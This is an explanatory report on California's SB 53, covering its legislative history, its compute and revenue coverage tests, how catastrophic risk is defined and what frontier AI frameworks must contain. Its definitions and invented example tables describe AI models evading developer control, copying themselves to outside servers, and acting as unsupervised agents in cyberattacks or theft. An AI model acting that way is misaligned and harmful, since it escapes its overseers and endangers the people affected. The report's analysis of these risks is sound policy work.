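# Frontier AI Frameworks and Transparency Reports under California's SB 53

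## What is SB 53 and where did it come from?

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law about the safety of AI models trained with the most computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The largest AI developers must publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe, and they must follow it. With each new frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report. The largest developers must also send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. Every frontier developer must report certain serious incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), normally within 15 days.

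SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires companies to publish how they address the gravest risks and holds them liable if they make false statements or break their own rules. It sets no safety standard for models and does not require developers to get a licence before a release. The act also protects employees who report dangers and starts planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

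### Foundation models and training compute

SB 53 defines a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Anthropic's Claude, for example, learns from an enormous body of material and can write code, translate, or explain chemistry. Netflix's recommendation system is not a foundation model because it learns from viewing habits and only suggests shows. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time.

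Legislators use training compute as a proxy for which models are "most capable", because capability is hard to measure directly. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to adjust a model's weights, the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. One practical advantage of this measure, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer, et al., 2025), is that a developer can estimate the number when budgeting, before training begins, whereas nobody knows how a model scores on a test of dangerous abilities until the model exists. But the proxy is imperfect, and the report cites R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a sign that a given level of performance now takes less compute to build. Much recent progress has also come from letting models compute for longer while they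 answer, which adds nothing to the training total.

### The voluntary frameworks

Between 2023 and 2025, before any American law required it, leading AI developers began publishing safety frameworks. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft adopted similar documents. Typically, a company sets a threshold for a dangerous capability in advance, tests each new model against it, and promises stronger safeguards once a model crosses it.

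Anthropic applied the scheme in 2025. Its policy called for protections called ASL-3 once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, the company reported a "substantial probability" that its next model might need these protections. In May it added them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had that capability.

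Developers including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. None of this was legally binding, and a company could loosen its framework whenever a competitor pulled ahead. In SB 53's opening findings, the Legislature called the frameworks an industry best practice but found that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough. In his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener, the San Francisco Democrat who wrote the bill, presented it as a way to turn the voluntary promises into law.

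### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt. His first, SB 1047, passed the Legislature in August 2024 and went a good deal further. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarised its requirements in an analysis of 11 September 2025. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million would have had to put safety protocols in place before training began, including a way to shut the model down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An outside auditor would have checked their compliance, and a new state Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance and updated the bill's scope. Penalties would have started at up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training. Critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier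 to open-source development, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that OpenAI was among the companies that resisted the bill.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He objected that the bill ignored where a system was used and would apply stringent standards to a large model even when it performed the most basic functions. He wanted any rule to be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before regulating AI, and he allowed that California might have to act alone if Congress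 did nothing.

The complaint about size applies at least as strongly to SB 53, which he signed a year later. The law still picks out models by training compute, and it adds a revenue test. The Legislature more or less conceded this in its findings, where it acknowledged that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and called for further legislation. The two bills differ instead in how much they require of the companies they cover.

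### The California Report and the case for disclosure

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, to study the question. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. The report set out a principle of "trust but verify", meaning that policy should draw on developers' expertise because they know their own technology best, but someone else must be able to check their claims. It did not endorse any bill.

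The argument starts from the "evidence dilemma," a term used earlier by an international panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. If governments act early, on thin evidence, their rules may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for proof, society may be unprepared for a sudden jump in AI capabilities. The evidence is already solid for some harms, such as scams and biased outputs. It is growing but unclear for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control over a model, and experts' estimates of when such harm might arrive range from months to decades.

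Companies hold the best evidence on these risks, and Bommasani and colleagues found that they disclose little of it. They cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which major developers scored an average of 31% for disclosing what they do to reduce risks and 15% for disclosing the effects of their models once in use. A duty to publish addresses the dilemma directly, because it produces evidence whether or not the risks prove serious. It also lets legislators avoid writing technical rules too early. The working group judged current methods of testing models "nascent and ad hoc", so a statute that required one of them would probably become outdated. Disclosure need not be expensive, since companies already produce much of the information for their own purposes.

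The working group supported this with history. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, and they spent years sowing doubt about it. (The authors add that they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies.)

The tobacco case is weak support for relying on disclosure alone, though. The US Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer in a public report in 1964. Two years later the federal government required a single line on cigarette packs, a weak warning that the industry had lobbied for, and smoking did not change as much as it might have with a stronger one. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient", so they recommended combining it with independent evaluation, whistleblower protection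 and a system for reporting incidents.

### From the July expansion to the September amendments

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and the state Senate passed it 37-0 on 28 May. The bill then dealt with CalCompute and whistleblowers, so the vote is little evidence of support for the present law. Wiener added the transparency duties in July, three weeks after the working group reported and shortly after the US Senate voted 99-1 against a ban on state AI regulation.

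The July version of SB 53 was stricter than what became law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its analysis of 16 July, described a bill requiring developers to publish their safety protocols "in specific detail", along with their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The committee then strengthened the bill with amendments requiring yearly independent audits, which would begin in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow.

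Two further rounds of amendment, on 2 and 5 September, cut much of this back. In its September analysis the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained the changes as a response to the bill's opponents and listed them:

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue test for a large developer | $100 million | $500 million |
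| Foundation models below the compute line | Within the bill | Outside it |
| Who updates the definitions | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |
| Safety protocol | Detailed, for every covered developer | Simpler "frontier AI framework", for large developers only; a shorter transparency report for the rest |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to Cal OES |
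| Critical safety incidents | Some categories included events without harm | Some of those categories now require actual harm |
| False or misleading statements | Banned | Banned, except when reasonable and in good faith |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees only |
| Local rules on frontier models | Allowed | Preempted |
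| Exemptions from catastrophic risk | None | Publicly available information, lawful federal activity, falls in share value |

The amendments also merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk. However, they broadened the definition of a catastrophe to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, down from 100 in the July text.

Removing the audit requirement probably mattered most. It was the only provision that would have made an outsider check whether a company followed its own protocol, and the committee noted that it matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation. The enacted law requires a large developer to describe its approach to using third parties and to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a model, but it doesn't require the developer to hire any.

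### Supporters and opponents

The advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Labour unions, the University of California, Common Sense Media and many AI safety organisations supported it. Anthropic also supported it, and was the only frontier developer on the committee's list of supporters. Anthropic told the committee that it would prefer federal rules, but that AI progress would not pause until the federal government acted. It also argued that without minimum legal requirements, competition could push laboratories to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Meta and OpenAI lobbied against the bill, according to AI News' *California governor Newsom signs landmark AI safety bill SB 53* (2025), and OpenAI wrote the governor an open letter discouraging him from signing.

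The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless amended. In a joint letter, these three groups repeated Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that the law should be based on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. They had support from the working group, which had cautioned against thresholds based on company size, using DeepSeek as its example. The three groups also wanted 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, and they doubted that Cal OES could keep the internal-use summaries from hackers and foreign adversaries. In a letter about an earlier draft, the Chamber of Progress argued that malicious actors could exploit weaknesses that companies disclosed (California Office of Senate Floor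 Analyses, 2025).

The Assembly passed the amended bill 59-7 on 12 September, and the Senate agreed to the changes 29-8 the next day. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. In the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Li, Cuéllar and Chayes wrote that the act "moves us towards" the principles of their report.

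### Does disclosure make models safer?

Some critics thought the law required too little. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, argued that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened it and that provisions on safety and liability had been traded away. Unlike SB 1047, which would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, SB 53 does not forbid any release. A company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, so it could report candidly that a model is dangerous and then sell it, provided its own framework allowed that. Some scholars call the general problem "transparency washing", which means pursuing disclosure instead of any real change in conduct.

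Defenders reply that publicity changes incentives. If every large developer must show its safety practices, customers, journalists and rivals can see who falls behind. The working group expected this to produce a "race to the top", though it was counting on outside verification as well as disclosure. The act also goes beyond disclosure by legally requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks. But this means a company that makes precise and demanding promises takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague promises.

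It is hard to predict how much disclosure will achieve, and Bommasani and colleagues admit that transparency's effects are often diffuse and difficult to measure. The Legislature was also cautious. It stated in its last finding that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but the act imposes no general duty to take such care.

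## Which companies, models and risks does it cover?

SB 53 uses training compute to determine whether a company is a frontier developer, and revenue to determine whether a frontier developer is a large one, which has heavier duties. The definitions are in section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code, as reproduced by AGORA.

A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and learns from those that score well.

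A frontier developer is a person (in law this includes a company) who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. The person must have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the specification for a frontier model.

A large frontier developer is a frontier developer whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is a person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it.

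Commentators often run the two tests together. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, describes the act as applying to companies with revenue above $500 million that train a frontier model. In fact a start-up with no revenue is a frontier developer once it trains a model past 10^26 operations, and it owes the state and the public several things. A bank with $50 billion in revenue that only rents someone else's model owes nothing. The duties divide as follows:

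| Duty | Frontier developer below the revenue line | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework, follow it and review it yearly | No | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report with basic facts about each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Add summaries of catastrophic risk assessments to that report | No | Yes |
| Send internal-use summaries to Cal OES | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to Cal OES | Yes | Yes |
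| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk or its management | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statement about following its own framework | No | Yes |
| Neither silence nor punish safety staff who report dangers, and tell them their rights | Yes | Yes |
| Run an anonymous internal channel for such reports | No | Yes |

The left-hand column is weaker than it looks, because the act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

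A large developer's smaller models can also fall outside the act. Only frontier models need a transparency report, and the framework has to apply only to them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that training Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took about 1.5 × 10^26 operations and training the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 took about 5 × 10^25. If Anthropic released both today and those figures were right, Opus would need a report and Sonnet would not. But Epoch labels both figures speculative, and its range for Opus 4 is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so Opus could also fall below the threshold.

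### Counting the operations

For most language models, engineers estimate training compute with a simple approximation:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or a fragment of one. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the weights then takes about four more per parameter. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only those active parameters.

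Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 60 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations, which is below the 10^26 threshold. The company then uses another 4 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning to improve the model at mathematics and coding. This brings the total to 1.12 × 10^26, so the model is now a frontier model.

DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens for V3, the model on which it built R1. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold.

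The computation used in reinforcement learning is harder to count than that of ordinary training, because the model first has to write its attempts. Writing takes about two operations per active parameter per token, and learning from the result takes about six. The 4 × 10^25 operations in the example could therefore be 1 × 10^25 for writing 25 trillion tokens of attempts and 3 × 10^25 for learning from them. If the company left out the writing, its total would fall to 1.02 × 10^26, just above the 10^26 threshold. With 23 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.09 × 10^26 with the writing included but 9.96 × 10^25 without it, which is below the threshold.

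The statute includes "computing for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally means all the computing used for it. But SB 53 doesn't specify an accounting method, and other items are less clear. The statute counts the computing power a model "was trained using", which a company could reasonably read as covering only the model's own training run and not failed pilot runs. It is unclear whether the company should also count the compute that another model used to write the training data. An operation on low-precision numbers clearly counts as much as one on high-precision numbers, although hardware does it faster and more cheaply.

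Because the count is cumulative, a model can also pass the threshold after its release. If a company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and later adds 1.5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the updated version is a frontier model even though the original was not.

### Hard cases

Airbnb heavily uses Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen is open-weight, so anyone can download and modify it. Curl reads SB 53's compute count as including the base model's training, so if Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, it might become a frontier developer even though it has no part in advancing AI. Airbnb might not know that it had, because Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute it used.

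Airbnb has a good argument that it is not a frontier developer, based on a clause that Curl does not discuss. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who, in training the model, "has used, or intends to use" the required computing power. Alibaba used the computing power that went into Qwen, and Airbnb would add only a small fraction. This seems the better reading, but it leaves a gap. Suppose one company releases a base model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and a second company adds 2 × 10^25 of its own. The combined total makes the result a frontier model, but neither company has used 10^26 operations, so the model has no frontier developer and nobody has to publish anything about it. Curl has a similar worry about companies such as Cursor and Harvey, which could offer near-frontier products built on open weights with little oversight. He would count all the compute behind a model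 but restrict "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. That would probably need an amendment, since the current definition has no such test.

Distillation is a more serious problem for the compute rule. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", and the student can come close to the teacher's abilities with far less training. If the teacher took 3 × 10^26 operations and the student 3 × 10^25, the student is not a frontier model, because the statute does not add a teacher's compute to a student's. The student is also probably not a "material modification" of the teacher, since it is a separate model with its own weights. A company could therefore keep the teacher in-house and sell only the student without having to publish a transparency report for either. A large company would still have to cover the teacher in its framework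 and internal-use summaries. A company that distilled a rival's model through the rival's public service may have no obligations at all. Curl suggests counting the teacher's compute but concedes that officials would have trouble tracing it.

A company can fall under the act before it finishes a training run. If it starts a run planned for 3 × 10^26 operations, it becomes a frontier developer on the first day, because it has initiated the training and intends to use that much compute. It doesn't have a frontier model until the model itself has passed the act's compute threshold. A company with enough revenue therefore needs a framework before it has a frontier model, and the act gives newcomers no grace period. If the company abandons the run at 4 × 10^25 operations, it has still "initiated the training" on a literal reading, but in practice it has nothing to report on.

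The Legislature wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but the revenue test can also spare a well-funded laboratory at the frontier. A laboratory might raise $5 billion, sell almost nothing and train one of the most capable models in the world. Because investment is not revenue, it would not be a large frontier developer, and it would not have to write a framework or tell Cal OES about risks from internal use. If it kept the model to itself, it would not owe a transparency report either, since that duty begins with deployment. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and comply with whistleblower protections. The affiliate rule closes part of this gap by counting the revenue of a company that controls the laboratory, but it does not count the revenue of a minority investor without control.

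The calendar matters here too. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2026 becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027.

A foreign developer, such as a Chinese company that publishes its weights online, owes a transparency report like any other developer if it passes the compute threshold. None of the act's definitions depends on where a developer is based, and JD Supra likewise notes that the act is not expressly limited to companies in California. Open-weight models are not exempt, because deploying a model means making it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which includes publishing the weights. Enforcing the requirement abroad could be difficult, because California would have to learn how much compute the company used and then bring it before a court with jurisdiction over it.

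### Who appears to be over the line in late 2026

No public register of frontier developers exists, so outsiders must estimate which ones the law covers. The first model in Epoch AI's data trained with more than 10^26 operations was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030 if trends continued. These figures include only notable, publicly announced models whose compute it can estimate. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known training run.

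The word "known" matters because the leading models of late 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4, lack public compute estimates. The case for treating them as frontier models is based on how much computing capacity their makers have. At the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI had capacity equal to 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, and it had used roughly half its compute that year for research and training. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, half of OpenAI's capacity would perform 10^26 operations in about three and a half days. It would be surprising if a company with such resources had kept its best model below that threshold.

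| Developer | Evidence on compute | Over $500 million in revenue? | Frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Estimates for Grok-3 and Grok 4, both above 10^26 | Yes, with affiliates | Almost certainly |
| OpenAI | Capacity far beyond what the threshold requires | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Google | Probably one of the two leaders in computing capacity in 2025 | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Anthropic | Speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, with stronger models since | Yes | Almost certainly |
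| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | Ample hardware, but thinner evidence about particular models | Yes | Plausibly |
| Alibaba | No disclosure for Qwen | Yes | Unclear |
| DeepSeek | V3 far below the line; later models uncertain | Unclear | Unclear |

xAI shows the affiliate rule at work. It merged with the social network X in 2025, so it would probably pass the revenue test even if it sold little AI.

The act's coverage of individual models is less certain than its coverage of the companies at the top of the table. A company's flagship is probably above the compute threshold, but its cheaper models may be distilled or smaller, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether they are above it too. The developer makes the first judgment about whether the act applies to those models, using figures that nobody else has.

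### What makes a risk catastrophic

Most of the act's duties for covered companies concern "catastrophic risk", so the definition of that term largely determines what they must assess and disclose. A risk must meet every part of the definition.

The risk must be "foreseeable and material". The act sets no probability for either word, so a developer cannot tell from the text whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster qualifies. Foreseeability also changes with events. In September 2026, Newsom wrote in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) that there had been several apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products. After reports like those, a company would struggle to argue that such misuse was unforeseeable.

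The risk must come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. A model can therefore pose a catastrophic risk before anyone outside the company has access to it, for example if thieves could steal its weights. The model must "materially contribute" to the harm but doesn't have to be the only cause.

The harm must be on a large scale: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above $1 billion. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries are enough. Property can be intangible, such as data or cryptocurrency, but lost share value doesn't count.

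All of this harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or its user.

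The act excludes three sources of risk. The first is information that the model outputs, if people can already get it in substantially similar form from somewhere other than a foundation model. The second is the lawful activity of the federal government. The third is harm from a model working with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This last exclusion mostly repeats a requirement already in the definition.

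Some invented cases show where the boundaries fall. In each, assume that the developer could foresee the event and that the risk is material.

| Event | Catastrophic risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A model coaches an amateur through making a nerve agent, which kills 60 people | Yes | Expert help with a chemical weapon and more than 50 deaths |
| The same attack, but the model only repeated steps from a widely available textbook | No | The information was already public |
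| An unsupervised AI agent attacks a power company's computers and does $2 billion of damage | Yes | A cyberattack without human oversight |
| A criminal directs a model through every step of the same attack | Probably not | A human supervised it |
| An unsupervised agent steals $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency in one raid | Yes | Theft of intangible property |
| A new model wipes $300 billion off rival companies' share prices | No | Lost share value does not count |
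| A hospital's AI model miscalculates a dose and 80 patients die | Probably not | None of the listed conduct, unless the model evaded control |
| A model copies itself to an outside server, with no prospect of further harm | No | No casualties or property damage on the required scale |
| The US military lawfully uses a model in a strike that kills 100 people | No | Lawful federal activity |

The most troubling case is a hacker who uses a model as an expert assistant and checks each step. The Legislature's findings list AI-enabled hacking among the catastrophic dangers of advanced AI, but the hacker's checking is human supervision in the ordinary sense of the words, so this case generally falls outside the definition. The weapons category applies even when a human supervises the model, so it covers a model that helps a poisoner. The hacker's case could still qualify if the model also evaded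 its developer's control, but "evading" suggests something the model does itself, and a user tricking it into ignoring its rules is an awkward fit.

The words "single incident" exclude most harm that builds up slowly. Imagine AI agents that run 40,000 separate scams over a year and take $30,000 from each victim. Each scam is theft by false pretence, which the definition expressly includes. The thefts total $1.2 billion, but none comes close to the threshold on its own. A court might well treat them as one incident if one agent had run the whole campaign over a weekend on a single command, but probably not if thousands of unconnected users had each set up their own agent. The act does not define "incident", so there is no firm answer for the cases in between.

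One reasonable argument for limiting the law to single incidents is that a single disaster has a date and a traceable cause, so a developer can design tests around it. Without the limit, almost any widely used product could eventually reach 50 injuries or $1 billion in damage, and the assessments would become general audits of consumer harm. But AI models are unusual in that millions of copies can make the same mistake at once, so a frontier model may cause scattered harm with a common source. If a chatbot's conversations contributed to 200 suicides over a year, SB 53 would not cover that risk, both because there would be no single incident and because encouraging suicide is not among the kinds of conduct the law lists. A separate California law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots.

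The act's whistleblower protections define catastrophic risk slightly more broadly, to include risks from any foundation model, not just those trained with more than 10^26 operations. An employee who works on these risks at a frontier developer could therefore be protected when reporting a danger from one of the company's smaller models, even though the company doesn't have to publish a transparency report for that model.

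### Will the compute threshold last?

Critics of a fixed compute threshold expect more developers to cross it as computing gets cheaper, including some far behind the leaders. Epoch estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If Grok 4's training compute of 5 × 10^26 operations in mid-2025 was typical of the frontier and that growth continued, a leading run in mid-2027 would use about 1.25 × 10^28 operations. A model could then be subject to the act with less than a hundredth of that compute.

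Meanwhile, better methods will let capable models stay below the compute threshold. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes a pause in the growth of pretraining, the initial and usually largest stage of training, partly to a shortage of chips and data centres and partly to researchers finding more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. The pause makes the fivefold projection less certain, but the efficiency gains also weaken the link between compute and danger that the threshold relies on. SB 53 accounts for some of this shift by counting compute used for reinforcement learning, but it doesn't account for distillation.

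The revenue test partly addresses the problem of covering too many developers, because a small company that exceeds the compute threshold has only the lighter duties. The test doesn't extend the law to dangerous models trained with less than 10^26 operations.

The Legislature responded to this criticism by requiring a yearly review. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must advise whether the act's three main definitions (frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer) need changing, and in what way, so that they continue to cover models at the frontier, the developers who build those models and companies with ample resources. The department must consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. It must also consider similar thresholds elsewhere and align with any federal definition that is consistent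 with the act's purposes.

Other criteria in the same section make it hard to abandon compute. The department must favour definitions that are simple, that let developers know early whether they will be covered, and that outsiders can verify. A test based on dangerous capabilities would track the real concern more closely, but it would give no early warning, and experts would argue over the results. A compute threshold is simple and gives early warning, but it is hard for outsiders to verify, as Epoch's speculative estimates and Alibaba's silence about Qwen show. The department might do better to keep the threshold and supplement it, for instance by counting a teacher model's compute or adding a capability test for models just below the threshold.

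Section 22757.14 only lets the department send recommendations to the Legislature, which would have to pass a bill to change the law, although Curl writes that the department can update the definition of a frontier model itself. California bills normally take effect on the 1 January after they pass, so a change based on the first report would probably take effect in January 2028, unless legislators passed it as an urgency measure. If the fivefold trend held, frontier training runs would by then use more than 30 times as much compute as when Newsom signed SB 53.

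The California Department of Technology has so far collected comments on each of the three definitions. It accepted them through an online form until 1 June 2026 and promised information sessions on how to take part. It told contributors that it might publish their answers with their names. In August 2026, months before the filing deadline, the state's tracker of official reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing from the department.

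Newsom has since opened a second route to changing the law by ordering the Government Operations Agency in September to advise on amendments to the state's AI safety laws by 16 November. He asked about placing independent verifiers inside the laboratories of "all large frontier developers", among other measures, but did not ask for new compute or revenue thresholds. The agency may recommend broader changes. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should set baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, that would cover companies whose models are trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, in line with Newsom's objection to SB 1047.

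Outside experts also consider coverage unsettled. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi 2026), lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early design decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

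## What must a frontier AI framework contain?

SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as a company's "documented technical and organizational protocols" to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. Section 22757.12(a) of the Business and Professions Code, reproduced by AGORA, requires a large frontier developer to write, implement and comply with a framework, and to publish it clearly and conspicuously on its website.

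The company must write its protocols down, so it cannot rely on unwritten habits. To implement the framework, the company has to set up what it describes. If the framework describes a team that tests whether models could help someone make biological weapons, that team has to exist. To comply, the company has to follow the framework every time, so the team has to test every model the framework says it will test. Publishing the framework lets outsiders check the company's conduct against it, except for passages the company lawfully redacts.

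### How a promise becomes a duty

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to keep the commitments in their frameworks. No AI safety law required this in 2024. For example, if a developer's framework says outside experts will test every new model for two weeks before release, and the developer gives them only three days, it violates SB 53 even if the model is harmless. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes these commitments as legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The allegation against OpenAI over its GPT-5.3-Codex model is based on this duty.

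A company meets this duty by following its framework, even if the framework is weak and a disaster results. The duty probably doesn't cover everything in the document. A few companies' frameworks discuss unlawful discrimination, for example, but SB 53 defines a framework by its protocols for catastrophic risk, so a promise about discrimination is probably not enforceable under this section.

Some commitments are also too vague for anyone to say whether the company has broken them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study of twelve companies' documents for SaferAI, notes that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

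### No minimum standard

The framework must describe how the company "approaches" each of ten topics. The act doesn't specify how dangerous a model may be, which tests the company must run or how well its safeguards must work. A company can comply whether it tests its models every month or once a year. In its September 2025 analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill simply requires developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks.

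Companies therefore must say what they are doing but need not prove that it works, a weakness that Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) criticises. The school's separate *Gap Analysis* lists several things the act does not require, including red teaming (hiring people to attack a model in search of flaws) and the ability to shut a model down.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, goes further and argues that a company could publish a framework saying, in effect, that it does nothing about these risks because it thinks them unimportant. This probably overstates the problem. Such a document would contain no protocols, so the Attorney General could argue that the company has not written a framework at all. Two of the ten topics also presuppose that the company has thresholds and applies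 mitigations. But one crude threshold and one weak safeguard might be enough to answer the objection, and the group is right that the act has no test for whether a framework is sufficient.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends mandated transparency much as the governor's working group did, on the ground that AI changes too fast for detailed rules. This argument is stronger for risk measurement than for internal governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods for measuring the risks of frontier AI may not exist yet, whereas banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, board risk committees and internal audits. The Legislature could have required a risk officer without writing immature science into law, but it was no more specific about internal governance than about the other topics.

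### The ten topics

The answers below are invented. Those in the "thin" column would all be hard to challenge under the act, because it doesn't say how much detail a description needs.

| What the company must describe | A thin answer | A full answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Standards:** how it builds national and international standards and industry best practices into the framework | "We take relevant standards into account." | Names each standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and says which parts it follows and which it rejects |
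| **Capability thresholds:** how it decides that a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk | "We watch for capabilities that could cause severe harm." | A model crosses the threshold if novices using it complete 30% of the steps in a specified weapons-related test, which the company runs before every release |
| **Mitigations:** how it responds to the results of those assessments | "We apply appropriate safeguards." | Above the threshold, filters must stop 99% of attempts by expert testers to get dangerous help, or the company will not release the model |
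| **Deployment decisions:** how it reviews the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company | "Leadership considers safety before each launch." | A named committee reviews the evidence, records its reasons and can block the release |
| **Outside assessment:** how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards | "We may consult experts where appropriate." | Two outside groups get four weeks with each new model and may publish their findings |
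| **Updates:** how it revises the framework, and when a changed model needs new disclosures | "We revise this document from time to time." | Lists the events that trigger a revision, and treats a model as substantially modified if its score on any danger test rises by 5 points |
| **Security of model weights:** how it stops people from altering or taking unreleased weights | "We use industry-standard security." | Says which attackers it expects to stop, requires two people to approve any copying, and hires a firm to attempt a theft every year |
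| **Incident response:** how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents | "We investigate problems promptly." | Says who watches for incidents, who can suspend a model at night, and who reports to Cal OES |
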